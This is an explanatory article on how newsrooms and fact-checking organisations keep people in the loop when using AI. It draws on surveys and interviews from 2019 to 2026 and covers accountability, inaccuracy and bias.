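# Human-in-the-loop oversight in AI-assisted fact-checking and reporting

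## What does "human in the loop" mean in fact-checking and reporting?

A human in the loop is a person who must review, correct or approve the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it takes effect. The image of a loop comes from engineering, and Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find an early version in diagrams of remotely operated machines, where sensor readings travel to an operator and commands travel back. In news, the phrase usually means that a human editor reviews and corrects what the AI first produced, as Simon describes it in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*.

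Fact-checkers and journalists use AI because there is far more to monitor, read and write than their staff can manage. They want a person involved because the system may be wrong or slanted. How much that person does, and when, varies widely between newsrooms.

### Three kinds of checking

The oldest kind of fact-checking happens inside a publication. The New Yorker's well-known checking unit, set up in 1927, checks the magazine's own articles before they appear. The modern fact-checking movement, which The Jakarta Post's *The collapse of trust in facts* (2026) dates to the start of this century, checks claims that politicians, newspapers or social media users have made in public. Organisations such as Full Fact in Britain and PolitiFact in the United States investigate these claims and publish a verdict, such as "false" or "misleading".

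Verifying images and video is a separate craft, which involves finding out where and when footage was recorded and whether it has been altered. The BBC replaced its fact-checking unit, Reality Check, with BBC Verify in 2023, and Australia's public broadcaster made a similar change. PolitiFact's journalists first run frames of a video through a reverse image search, then check the file's metadata. One of them, Loreben Tuquero, says in KGUN 9's *AI is making fake news harder to spot* that misrepresented videos are still more common than AI-generated ones.

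These jobs overlap in practice. In *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023) describe their earlier study of a newsroom with no dedicated fact-checking team, where reporters checked facts repeatedly as they researched and wrote. When they interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a large British news organisation in late 2021, both organisations had specialist teams that met daily. The difference between the jobs matters when AI is used, because a reporter checking a summary of their own story already knows the right answer, unlike a fact-checker assessing a stranger's claim.

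### The fact-checking pipeline

Researchers describe fact-checking as a pipeline. *The state of human-centered NLP technology for fact-checking* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides it into choosing claims, retrieving evidence, predicting whether the claim is true, and explaining the result. Some laboratory tests use one system for most of these stages. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a single language model splits a claim into parts, gathers evidence and issues the verdict. Working fact-checkers have tended to adopt AI for individual tasks, most heavily at the start of the pipeline.

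**Finding claims.** On a typical weekday, software from the charity Full Fact goes through about a third of a million sentences from newspapers, broadcasts, social media and parliamentary records, according to the charity's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). A classifier labels the claims by type and removes those that nobody can verify, such as predictions. Full Fact reports that this cuts hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands. The software then scores the remaining claims for check-worthiness, meaning whether they are factual, important and doubtful enough to deserve a check. Thirteen of the fifteen Arab organisations surveyed for Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) said the tools made their work significantly faster, though their network lost access in 2025 after Google cut its funding.

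People then choose from the list. One news editor told Procter and colleagues that the tests were "spread, severity and amplification", meaning how far the claim has travelled, what harm it could do, and whether a fact-check would only give it more publicity. Someone also has to decide what the claim is. One fact-checker described an article which said that vaccines could not stop the coronavirus spreading. This was true if the writer meant that some vaccinated people still pass it on, but false if the writer meant that vaccination made no difference to the spread. The checker concluded from the rest of the article that the writer intended the second meaning.

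**Matching claims to earlier checks.** Public figures repeat themselves, so software compares new sentences with claims that fact-checkers have already investigated. Full Fact's early matching method often confused different people or places, so its developers added a component that recognises names. They have since adopted generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, because it needs fewer examples to learn from. A person then decides whether the old verdict still holds. Nakov, Corney and colleagues point out in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) that a claim about infection rates may be wrong one week and right the next.

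**Retrieving evidence.** AI can search, transcribe, translate and summarise material that a fact-checker would never have time to read or could not read. A person can throw out a weak source, add a better one, or get evidence that is not in any document. For example, Full Fact's staff offer the speaker a right of reply where appropriate, and the news organisation that Procter and colleagues studied rang experts by default, preferably several, to protect its reputation for impartiality.

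**Proposing a verdict** is the contested stage. Full Fact wrote in February 2025 that it never asks a model "Is this claim true?", but other developers now build tools to answer a similar question. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) presents RealTiCheck, which searches the web for evidence on claims less than a day old. It generates five questions that challenge the claim, retrieves the top ten results for each, assesses the passages one by one and adds up the findings. In Homeland Security News Wire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers*, Kumar explains that the tool reports whether sources support a claim, and does not call it true or false. Users shape every verdict by choosing in advance how much of the evidence must be favourable before a claim counts as supported. A threshold of 75% suits a newsroom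 that wants few wrong "supported" verdicts, while 25% strikes a balance between wrong verdicts and missed ones.

Another design lets the expert influence the model's reasoning rather than only accept or reject its verdict. In *Co-FactChecker* (2026), the system produces a verdict, a short explanation and a written trace of its reasoning. The expert comments on these, a second component turns the comments into edits to the trace, and the model continues from the edited trace to a new verdict.

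**Drafting the text.** The newest research task is writing the full fact-checking article. The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) cleans and groups a set of source documents, writes an article from them and then processes the citations. It is given a verdict that professionals have already reached, and it drafts the case for that verdict. As of early 2025, fact-checkers at Full Fact wrote the articles themselves and colleagues reviewed them.

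An AI agent can also run several of these stages in one go. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an agent to check 82 photographs from the social network X overnight. By morning it had written up its findings with links to sources. Caulfield built the agent and calls the results brilliant, but adds that the work "requires human validation".

### AI in reporting

Reporters use AI to transcribe interviews, translate, summarise, suggest headlines and sometimes write drafts. The natural point for a person to step in depends on the task. A reporter can replay the passage they want to quote, a bilingual colleague can check a translation against the original, and whoever wrote a story can quickly tell whether a summary misses the story's main point.

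Norway has some well-described examples. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that at VG, the country's largest newspaper, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions first, and in October 2026 it rejected roughly one in six across the newsrooms that use the system. Then a journalist checks them and, in some newsrooms, an editor as well. The regional daily Bergens Tidende does not let AI write its reporters' stories, but AI does write short versions of finished ones, which the reporter and then an editor must check. (Trattner runs a research centre that Bergens Tidende and the group that owns both papers help to fund.)

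The German tabloid Express goes further. It publishes articles written mostly with AI under the byline Klara Indernach, whose initials are the German abbreviation for AI. A note under each piece, which Simon quotes, says that the editorial team has edited and checked the text, and names the editor responsible. This is a sign-off, meaning final approval by a named person who is accountable for the published article.

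### Four arrangements under one name

In all of those cases, a person stands between the machine and the reader, but people also use "human in the loop" for arrangements where no one does.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every item | Reads each item, then approves, corrects or rejects it | Nothing appears |
| Selective review | Reads only the items that a rule flags or a sample picks out | Items outside the selection appear unread |
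| Supervision | Watches the system run and can stop or override it | Everything appears |
| Later correction | Amends or withdraws items after publication | Errors stay up |

The right-hand column matters most. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that a person is in the loop only when the process cannot produce an effective result without them. They call this a gate. A person who can intervene in a process that otherwise runs by itself is "on the loop", and works as a switch. A mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become. By this definition an editor who approves forty summaries without reading them is still in the loop, so the label says where the person stands and nothing about how well they check. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the obvious worry.)

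Under selective review, people check some items before they go through, and the rest go through unchecked. RealTiCheck's developers have something like this in mind when they hope to free fact-checkers for the harder claims. One organisation can use different arrangements at different stages. At Full Fact, people write and review every article, but claim-finding is selective. Staff choose from the sentences the filter lets through, and no one sees a discarded sentence unless they look for it.

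Supervision would describe an editor who watches AI summaries of a televised debate go live and can pull the feed. Caulfield predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that works in batches. He does not say whether each finished check will wait for a person, so it is unclear whether this would be supervision in the table's sense. For Baum and Laux, the deciding factor is whether someone can still act before the item takes effect, regardless of the length of the delay.

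During the 2024 Democratic convention, the American political news outlet Politico ran AI-written live summaries. The journalists' union, quoted by Ponsford in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025), said an arbitrator found that these went onto the homepage "without human editing". The union's contract required human oversight (NewsGuild, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, 2025). When no editor checks the text first, errors can only be corrected after publication. Periodic audits have a similar limit. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) classes the review of logs as oversight "on the loop" with a delay. Such a review can improve future output but cannot take back what readers have already seen.

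Official definitions have not helped to distinguish these meanings. The European Union's expert group on AI, in guidelines quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, defined human-in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". That wording requires only that a person be able to intervene, so an editor with a stop button could claim to meet it. Wilson and colleagues cite a typical academic definition that requires only human input "at some level", which they consider practically meaningless. Their word for using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe is "humanwashing", modelled on greenwashing. They are writing about automated decisions in general, and newsrooms usually mean something stricter. Even so, Stenbom Swedling, in *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, observes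 that newsroom policies emphasise supervision but rarely cover the practicalities.

"Mandatory human intervention" is narrower than "human in the loop" as people commonly use it. It means that a person must approve every item before it is published.

### Inaccuracy and bias

The person is there to catch two kinds of fault. The simpler kind is inaccuracy, which takes several forms. For example, an AI system might summarise a meeting at which a town council voted to close its library once a new one opens. If the summary quotes the mayor calling it "a sad day" when the mayor never spoke, that is a hallucination, a fluent statement that the system made up or that its sources do not support. If it names last year's mayor, it has used an outdated fact. If the headline reads "Council votes to close library", every word is accurate, but it leaves out the context that a new library will open first.

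The kind of error depends on the task. An editor at Bergens Tidende told Trattner that its short versions "almost never" contain hallucinations and more often have clumsy grammar or miss the main point. A colleague at the parent company, speaking of AI-generated content in general, called hallucinations "surprisingly common".

Bias is a systematic slant in what a system or a person selects, how they word it or what they conclude. It can enter at any stage of the pipeline, as these invented cases illustrate:

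- Claim selection: a tool favours sentences with numbers in them, so a party that campaigns on statistics gets more checks than one that campaigns on anecdotes.
- Sources: on every claim about rents, the search returns reports from landlords' associations and hardly any from tenants' groups.
- Wording: in AI summaries of strikes, employers "explain" and unions "claim".
- Language coverage: a health rumour sets off an alert in English and goes unnoticed in Somali.
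- Verdicts: two politicians exaggerate by the same amount, and one gets "misleading" while the other gets "false".

Some of this comes from reasonable choices. Checking the most widely shared claims first protects the most readers, but Das and colleagues warn that it can neglect minority groups, whom misinformation may harm more. People are not neutral either. David Caswell, who worked for the BBC during the 2016 Brexit referendum and now advises newsroom leaders, recalls in Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that the newsroom missed the anger behind the vote because its staff all lived in and around London.

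A reviewer can check a fact against a document or with a phone call, but that may not reveal bias, because a biased item may contain nothing false. Suppose two parties each make 100 claims worth checking, and a tool flags 60 from one and 40 from the other. All 100 flagged claims deserve checking, so an editor who reviews them one at a time will find nothing to correct. The 60–40 split is also weak evidence of bias until somebody counts the claims the tool passed over, since one party may have made more claims that needed checking.

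James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, says, for example, that nobody can tell from one translated text whether a system favours male pronouns, but the pattern is visible across 10,000. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, therefore wants people to review the output as a whole as well as single items, and he calls that a human in the loop too.

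## Has practitioners' insistence on human intervention changed since 2019?

Journalists and fact-checkers wanted people to stay in control of AI in 2019, and as far as surveys show, they still do. Over the same period, they began using AI much more, and for tasks they once reserved for people. The evidence that use has grown is stronger than the evidence that views have stayed the same, because surveys count uses of AI but gather views on human review mostly from written comments and interviews.

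### Newsrooms in 2019 and 2023

The comparison for newsrooms in general relies on two global surveys by JournalismAI, a project at the London School of Economics (LSE). The first, *New powers, new responsibilities* (Beckett, 2019), collected answers from 71 news organisations in 32 countries. Organisations could answer as a team, and 116 people contributed. Only 8% of them worked in editorial departments, compared with 23% in leadership and 21% in innovation. The answers therefore come more from people bringing AI into newsrooms than from the editors who would have to check its output.

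AI did fairly basic work at the time. Journalists used it, for example, to search leaked documents or personalise what readers saw, and some newsrooms had it write very simple reports. Even the most advanced newsrooms told Beckett that AI had supplemented their work rather than transformed it.

About half of the respondents raised concerns about bias. Beckett distinguishes technical bias, such as the categories a newsroom uses to sort its data, from bias that is unfair to particular groups, such as racial or gender bias. Beckett thinks every system has some bias, so newsrooms need to know about it and manage it.

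Several respondents wanted to fix the system itself. One newsroom constantly retrained its models and tested them for bias. Another tried to remove bias from its training data, and argued that nobody should use a dataset for editorial purposes unless they could describe its biases. A third had found AI very unreliable at counting male and female sources, particularly those with foreign names, and thought it safer not to use it for that. There was also a call for a watchdog, inside or outside the newsroom, to question bias regularly.

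One respondent was more worried that people might fall into "complacency and over reliance on algorithms", which having a person in the loop does little to prevent.

Beckett also asked how newsrooms should balance artificial and human intelligence. Respondents feared that journalism would lose its human element, and some wondered whether automation would lower the status of news work or erode basic skills. Beckett concluded that journalists would have to do more to monitor the machines. The respondent who came closest to demanding human review listed jobs that AI might do, such as personalising news feeds and recognising faces, and then wrote of the need to "keep a strong human basis for each meaningful decision".

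That requirement is loose, because it leaves trivial decisions to the machine and editors could arguably meet it by setting rules in advance. One organisation did something similar. The system that chose stories for its readers used an "editorial score" based on people's judgement of how important a topic was. Such a score lets editors influence thousands of recommendations without approving any of them. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the discussion of bias or the one on human intelligence.

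The second survey ran from April to July 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *Generating Change*, Beckett and Yaseen surveyed 105 organisations in 46 countries. More than three-quarters used AI somewhere in gathering, producing or distributing news, and about 85% had at least experimented with generative AI. Beckett and Yaseen write that the emphasis on a human-in-the-loop approach "has not changed much" since 2019, and that newsrooms still considered human intervention "crucial to mitigating potential harms like bias and inaccuracy".

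Some of the wording was stronger than before. One respondent wrote that "human criteria will always be essential in the whole fact-checking process", however advanced AI became. Another called for "the constant and mandatory intervention of the human factor" when newsrooms integrate AI. The second statement could mean that a person must approve every item, or only that people must stay involved as a newsroom introduces AI.

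Respondents disagreed about where AI should be used. One wanted to keep it out of direct editorial roles for now. Another saw fact-checking, data analysis and distribution as safer uses and thought AI should concentrate on them. One organisation already reported savings of more than 80% in searching for statements it could verify.

Beckett and Yaseen also asked whether newsrooms used any techniques to reduce bias in their systems, and few could give a solid example. One organisation tested its recommendation and language systems for basic types of bias. When it found a problem, it changed the training data or wrote rules to override the output, but it had not yet worked out what to do about generative AI. Another had tried a "red team", a group whose job is to look for faults in a system, and was interested in an ethics committee that would follow an algorithm from the start. It warned that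 such work was hard to do properly with the small AI teams that newsrooms have. Others understood the idea but not the steps, and several did not know whether their organisation did anything of the kind. (Beckett and Yaseen note that respondents' technical knowledge varied widely, so some newsrooms may have done more than the person filling in the form knew.)

Newsrooms had no technical remedies, so they relied on being open about their use of AI and keeping people involved. These measures address inaccuracy better than bias, which a person reviewing one item at a time can easily miss.

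### How much the comparison can bear

Only 16 of the 71 organisations in the original survey took part again in 2023, when 89 of the 105 participants were new. The surveys therefore show that two largely different groups gave similar answers, but they cannot show whether anyone kept or changed their mind.

Neither group was representative, as the survey reports acknowledge. The 2019 respondents were mostly early adopters and came disproportionately from the United States and Europe. For 2023, the researchers deliberately invited smaller newsrooms and more newsrooms from Latin America, Africa and Asia. If anything, this difference makes the groups' agreement more informative, because it suggests that the wish for human control was not limited to rich newsrooms with technical staff.

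A bigger problem is that "has not changed much" is the researchers' interpretation of written answers, and they give no percentage. If the number of organisations mentioning human review had risen from 20 in 2019 to 70 in 2023, or the proportion had halved, a reader could not distinguish that from no change.

The most comparable figures from the two years measure concern about AI. In 2019, 60% of respondents were concerned about how AI might affect their journalism, and in 2023 just over 60% were concerned about its ethical implications, including for editorial quality. The questions differ, and people can worry about AI without wanting a person to approve everything it produces.

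Google paid for both surveys through its News Initiative. It also supplies AI tools to newsrooms, so it benefits if they conclude that AI is fine as long as a person stays in charge. There is no sign that the funding shaped the findings, and both reports include plenty of criticism of technology companies, but the funding is still a reason to want evidence from other sources.

### What fact-checkers said before ChatGPT

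The evidence on fact-checkers starts a little earlier. For the Reuters Institute's *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking* (2018), Lucas Graves reviewed recent research and interviewed fact-checkers and computer scientists. Graves concluded that much of the work needs judgement and a sensitivity to context that were "far out of reach" for fully automated systems. Automation was also limited because language software worked best in English, reliable official data was hard to get, and transcripts of television and government proceedings were messy.

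In February and March 2020, Full Fact interviewed 19 fact-checking organisations around the world, including itself, for about 90 minutes each. Facebook, which paid many fact-checkers to assess posts on its platform, funded the work. According to Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), some people took "automated fact checking" to mean software that helped with separate stages of the job, while others pictured a robot that did all of it. One interviewee could not imagine a world with automated fact-checking, and another called it "the future".

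The fact-checking organisations agreed only that machines would not replace human fact-checkers any time soon. That prediction about jobs is compatible with quite different rules about publication. Ellinika Hoaxes in Greece stated a rule: "Fact checks have to go through a human before publishing." This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Chequeado in Argentina made the milder point that automation could not be the only tool. Teyit in Turkey thought that using software to verify claims was a dead end, though it could help find out whether someone had already checked a claim.

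Fact-checkers were keener on help at the start of the pipeline. When Full Fact surveyed 47 respondents on which technologies would be most useful to them, the most popular was a tool that finds claims and shows how far they have spread. Full Fact had a prototype that checked simple numerical claims against official statistics, but it worked in only a small fraction of cases.

Two European studies from 2022 had similar findings. For *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers*, Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 journalists and fact-checkers, 14 of them in the Nordic countries. They found no opposition to automation that would speed up the work or take over the boring parts. Interviewees most wanted tools to monitor social media and political debates, detect claims and verify videos in context. They had doubts about a product that ran entirely unmonitored, and one had a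 more personal objection: "I love my job. Don't make it too much automated."

Dierickx and colleagues concluded that there was "an implicit need for keeping humans in the loop". "Implicit" here means that the researchers inferred this need from the interviews. Their examples of keeping humans in the loop were involving fact-checkers in the design of tools, having them label the data that software learns from, and giving them first drafts to improve. These arrangements differ from an editor's sign-off. Improving a draft does put a person between the machine and the reader, but people who label data have no say over the verdicts that the finished software later issues.

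For *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022), Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations between December 2021 and February 2022. In spring 2022 they surveyed 24 people from 21 organisations in 20 European countries. The survey sample was small but covered about 62% of the active European members of the International Fact-Checking Network, whose members sign up to a common code of principles.

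The interviewees saw evaluating a claim as work for people. It meant calling experts, getting cautious officials to clarify their figures, and sometimes asking the author of a claim to back it up. Software was more promising for finding evidence. Most interviewees would have liked searchable transcripts in their own languages, since they often watched hours of video without finding anything.

The survey that followed was about where people wanted help. Respondents rated how often they had to do each of 13 tasks, from 1 to 6, and how difficult it was, from 1 to 5. Hrckova and colleagues then multiplied the two median scores. The result could range from 1, for a task that people never did and found no trouble, to 30, for one that they did several times a day and found a serious burden. This is a sensible way to decide which tools to build, but it cannot show whether fact-checkers would let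 a tool publish anything without their involvement, because a tiresome task can still need a person to check the result.

According to the interviews, none of these organisations published a fact-check without consulting at least one editor, even when an experienced professional had written it. Human review was therefore part of their normal editorial process, not a safeguard they invented because they distrusted machines. If they publish AI output without reading it, they hold software to a lower standard than their own colleagues.

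Hrckova and colleagues, however, did not want people to watch the machine all the time. Their title uses "autonomation", a term from Toyota's factories for a system that separates people's work from the machine's. People can quickly correct the machine's mistakes but do not have to keep judging whether it is working properly. This is looser than the "constant and mandatory" intervention that the LSE respondent asked for a year later, so people who favour human control can disagree about how much of it is useful.

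### The fact-checkers' surveys from 2024 to 2026

The International Fact-Checking Network surveys its members every year and added questions about AI in early 2024. Around four-fifths of members reply each time, so the results come much closer to a full count of the profession than the LSE surveys do. The figures below come from the Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2023* (2024), *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) and *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), each named for the year before its survey. A dash means the Network published no figure.

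| | January to March 2024 | January to February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations (countries) | 137 (at least 69) | 141 (67) | 141 (71) |
| **Use of AI** | | | |
| Research | 55% | 53.6% | 77.4% |
| Translation | – | – | 55.5% |
| Content such as images and video | – | 15% | 37.2% |
| Drafting, writing or editing | – | 14.3% | 30.7% |
| Audience engagement | – | 8.6% | 14.6% |
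| No use of AI | – | 20% | 5.1% |
| **Obstacles** | | | |
| Ethical or editorial concerns | – | 48.5% | 54% |
| High costs | – | 46.3% | 48.9% |
| Too few reliable tools | – | 40.3% | 44.5% |
| Weakness in languages other than English | – | 34.3% | 36.5% |
| Lack of technical expertise | – | 41% | 35% |
| **Policy and expectations** | | | |
| Has guidelines on AI | 16% | 32% | 50.4% |
| Expected role over three years | 69% limited | 66.9% supporting, 12.9% leading | 73% supporting, 5.8% leading |

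AI use clearly grew, but some rises in the table are smaller than they look because the Network reworded its options. "Preliminary research" in 2025 became "research or information gathering" in 2026, which is broader. "Drafting reports" became "writing or editing", so an organisation that only uses AI to tidy up a paragraph could now tick that option. Translation was not a separate option in 2025, and some of the organisations that ticked "other" that year may already have used AI for it. The fall in the share that do not use AI at all, from 20% to 5.1%, is easier to trust.

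Answers to the Network's question about disclosure are the best indication that more organisations are using AI in the fact-checks they publish. In early 2025, 74.8% of organisations said they did not use AI for a significant part of writing fact-checks, 16.5% said they used it and told their readers, and 5.8% said they used it without telling them. A year later, 40% said they told readers when AI played a significant part in producing a fact-check, 4.6% said they did not, and 51.5% said the question did not apply to them.

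The share of organisations that give AI a significant part appears to have doubled in a year, from about 22% to about 45%. The true change may be smaller, because "producing" a fact-check is broader than "writing" one, and some of the 40% may have had a disclosure policy that they rarely needed to use. Even so, it is quite a change from 2022, when none of the people Dierickx and colleagues interviewed raised the idea of automating the writing, though some found writing the dullest part of the job.

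Published results from the three surveys include no question on whether a person must approve what AI produces. The closest available measure is the role organisations expect AI to play. The share expecting it to take the lead fell from 12.9% in 2025 to 5.8% in 2026, while their use of AI grew. This suggests that experience with AI has not made fact-checkers more willing to give it control.

I would be wrong to read too much into it, though.

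The answers for 2025 add up to about 110%, so some organisations evidently chose more than one. Part of the fall may therefore come from a change in how the Network asked the question. Expecting AI to play a supporting role is also different from demanding that it do so. A supporting role need not involve any human checking either, since an organisation could use AI to translate its fact-checks, publish the translations unread, and still accurately describe the AI's role as support.

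The obstacles fact-checkers reported support the same conclusion as their expectations, with fewer complications. Lack of expertise became a less common complaint, as one would expect when people get used to a technology. Ethical and editorial concerns were the most common obstacle in 2025 and became more common in 2026. That category could include anything from invented quotations to copyright, so it does not measure support for human review, but fact-checkers clearly remain concerned even as they become more familiar with AI.

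They have also been writing guidelines on AI. In early 2024, only 16% had guidelines on AI chatbots, and 98% wanted the Network to lead an effort to recommend some. By February 2026, half had formal guidelines on AI tools and another 27% were developing them. Of those with guidelines, 79.8% said theirs covered ethical standards such as disclosure.

### An old principle applied to new work

Much of what fact-checkers said before ChatGPT was a prediction about what machines would be able to do, and some of those predictions no longer hold. In 2020, Full Fact's interviewees saw automated research as a distant fantasy. By 2026, Caulfield's agent was doing such research overnight, yet Caulfield still insisted on human validation. The LSE respondent who wanted human criteria "no matter how advanced AI becomes" took the same position in 2023, before such agents were available. People who hold this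 view would want human involvement even if machines did the job well, although they will need better arguments as machines improve.

Following the principle also takes more work than it used to. In 2020, the tool fact-checkers most wanted was one that found claims. A person still has to choose a claim, investigate it and write the article, so human involvement adds no extra work. A translation or a draft is ready to publish as soon as the software has finished, so someone has to set aside time to read it, and in 2025 more fact-checking organisations reduced their staff than expanded it.

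## Why do practitioners want a person to decide?

Most of the reasons fact-checkers give concern what AI does badly. It misreads context, makes up sources and works better in English than in many other languages. Better AI could remove these reasons. Fact-checkers also say that somebody has to answer for a published verdict, which would be true even if the software never made a mistake. This is a good argument for having a responsible publisher, but it does not by itself require anyone to read every item before publication.

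### What fact-checkers told researchers

In 2021, Procter and colleagues asked their eight British interviewees, four of them fact-checkers, whether automating fact-checking was possible or desirable. The researchers concluded that interviewees took it for granted that the fact-checker must be the "final arbiter" of a claim.

Staff at Full Fact and the news organisation want to decide which evidence is good enough to publish and how to present it, but neither organisation wants the public to see it as the judge of what is true. Full Fact sets out the evidence in neutral language, the news organisation quotes experts, and both leave readers to make up their own minds.

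The most explicit demand for human review comes from a larger study, Wolfe and Mitra's (2024) *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*. It reports on 30 interviews with 38 people at 29 organisations in 19 countries, held between October 2023 and January 2024. Every participant described human review of AI-generated material as "non-negotiable" for the quality of published fact-checks. Their agreement is good evidence that the view is widespread in the profession. However, the participants were volunteers, and most worked for members or partners of the International Fact-Checking Network, whose code they had already accepted.

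*Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports the most recent interviews, held from May to September 2025 with 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations that operate in 41 countries. Participants described language models as assistants in work that people led, although some of the organisations had built their own AI systems and some ran chatbots that check claims for the public. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), which is about Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users add corrections to posts, uses the same interviews, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence on what fact-checkers think.

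None of these researchers report asking which objections would survive a much better machine, so the answer has to come from the objections themselves.

### Reasons that better AI could remove

A claim often needs interpreting before anyone can check it. One fact-checker told Procter and colleagues about a television programme on which two people argued, correctly, that vaccination greatly reduces the risk of going to hospital. To support this, they said that 90% of Covid patients in hospital were unvaccinated, but the real figure was about 36%. Software could look up the number, but the fact-checker also had to decide how much a false number matters when it supports a true conclusion. The fact-checker thought the claim was worth correcting because it had aired on national television and people had made it many times, though its potential for harm was probably lower than that of other claims.

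Practitioners also say that AI misreads tone and local context. Someone at the news organisation complained that search tools missed sarcasm, particularly the British habit of repeating a statement back to mock it. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, an interviewee objected that companies program their platforms' AI in one part of the world but people use it everywhere, so it misunderstands questions and takes them out of context.

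How long this objection will last is uncertain, because software already does some of the work that people thought needed judgement. As of 2021, a data scientist at Full Fact had always refused to write an algorithm to predict which claims were worth checking, on the grounds that fact-checkers debated each choice for hours. By 2025, Full Fact's software was scoring claims for check-worthiness.

Judging sources also takes background knowledge. One of Procter and colleagues' interviewees described groups whose names suggest they want action on climate change, but which are coalitions of coal producers. Before quoting an expert, Full Fact's staff look at the person's qualifications, earlier statements and possible conflicts of interest. A participant in Wolfe and Mitra's study doubted that a model would consider whether an expert was in disgrace. The participant accepted that people are biased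 too, but said that many colleagues look at each fact-check and the experts in it.

People under pressure also search for evidence badly. An interviewee in the British study admitted that journalists in a hurry return to the same websites, often ones likely to confirm what they already think. AI might well search more widely. It is at more of a disadvantage with new claims, since nobody may yet have written anything that refutes them. A developer in Wolfe and Mitra's study distrusted academic tests of AI because researchers run them long enough after a claim appears that a web search brings up plenty of relevant material. The first fact-checker to look into a claim may have to phone an expert instead.

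Fact-checkers also want readers to be able to repeat their work. The International Fact-Checking Network's code requires members to give their sources in enough detail for readers to do so, unless that would endanger a source. One participant found ChatGPT "largely unusable" because it made up sources. Another said it was hard to explain research done with AI when fact-checkers did not understand how the models worked.

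The complaint about invented sources is the more serious of the two, because a made-up source leaves the verdict without support and someone has to open the links to find out. Not knowing how a model works matters less if the links lead to evidence that justifies the verdict, since readers cannot inspect a human fact-checker's thoughts either. In 2021, Full Fact's data scientist thought a useful explanation would consist mainly of extracts, quotations and links to primary sources. AI agents such as Caulfield's now provide links, but Bozkurt and colleagues found that fact-checkers still had trouble tracing AI output to its sources in 2025. Readers also cannot see from the links what evidence the system left out, even if every link works.

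Three of Wolfe and Mitra's participants said that AI tools worked well in English but poorly in languages with little training data, particularly local African ones. Bozkurt and colleagues' interviewees still reported uneven performance across languages in 2025. A human check helps with this only if the person knows the language. One fact-checker used a model to write Google searches because doing it by hand would have taken hours, but the searches were often in languages the fact-checker did not speak and so could not judge.

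Language models are also unpredictable. They usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. This fits badly with the Network's rule that members follow the same process for every fact-check. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants described combining several prompts and taking the majority answer, then wondering whether anyone should really use the technology this way.

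Two others said that 90% accuracy was not enough. At that rate, an organisation that published 300 fact-checks a year would get 30 wrong. A practitioner at another organisation said that "it's hard for us to come back from a big mistake". These practitioners object to a particular error rate, which researchers can measure and developers can reduce.

The interviews contain limited evidence about fairness between political sides. Participants mostly spoke of bias in general, and Wolfe and Mitra themselves connected it to the Network's principle of non-partisanship. They point out that a model's answer depends heavily on the wording of the question and may reflect biases in its training data. At Full Fact, around three fact-checkers read each article before publication, partly to make sure it is neutral.

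Such readers can correct a loaded word more easily than a biased selection of claims. None of these studies tested whether people treat political parties more evenly than software does. A publisher could test a model for this by running the same claim through it a thousand times and changing only the party's name, which would be impossible with an editor. Fairness could therefore eventually become a reason to let software decide.

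One fact-checker in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* said that AI alone should not decide what is true because it is "not fully capable of fact-checking all content". As AI becomes more capable, anyone who holds that view should be willing to relax the requirement that a person decide.

### Someone has to answer for the verdict

Fact-checkers often state publicly that a particular person said something false. That person may demand a correction, complain or sue, and somebody has to deal with it. Practitioners want a person to decide because software, however accurate, cannot be fired or made to pay damages.

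Interviewees discussed this more as a matter of reputation than of law. Wolfe and Mitra's participants raised reputational risk more often than any other organisational obstacle. An editor told Procter and colleagues that if you accuse others of spreading disinformation and then get something wrong yourself, "It's an open goal". The Network's code requires members to publish a corrections policy and follow it, so someone has to be able to recognise a mistake and correct it.

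Reviewing a fact-check prepares people to answer complaints about it. One of Full Fact's fact-checkers says the reviewer does almost as much work as the writer, because they rebuild the evidence from scratch. This catches errors and means that at least two people understand the subject. When a politician's office rings to complain, either of them can explain why the article says what it does.

### Does that mean checking every item?

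Publishers already take responsibility for material that nobody has read. A newspaper that prints share prices from a data feed must correct any errors, although no editor approves each price. A fact-checking organisation could likewise publish automated work under its own name, keep a record of the evidence, and appoint someone to handle complaints and corrections.

On Community Notes, people can approve every item without anyone being accountable for it, whereas a publisher can be accountable for items that no one approved. A note appears only after contributors who have tended to rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. In June 2025, X began allowing AI to write notes, but people still approve every note through their ratings. Yet the fact-checkers in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* complained that contributors are anonymous or use pseudonyms, and that it is unclear who wrote a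 note or what standards apply.
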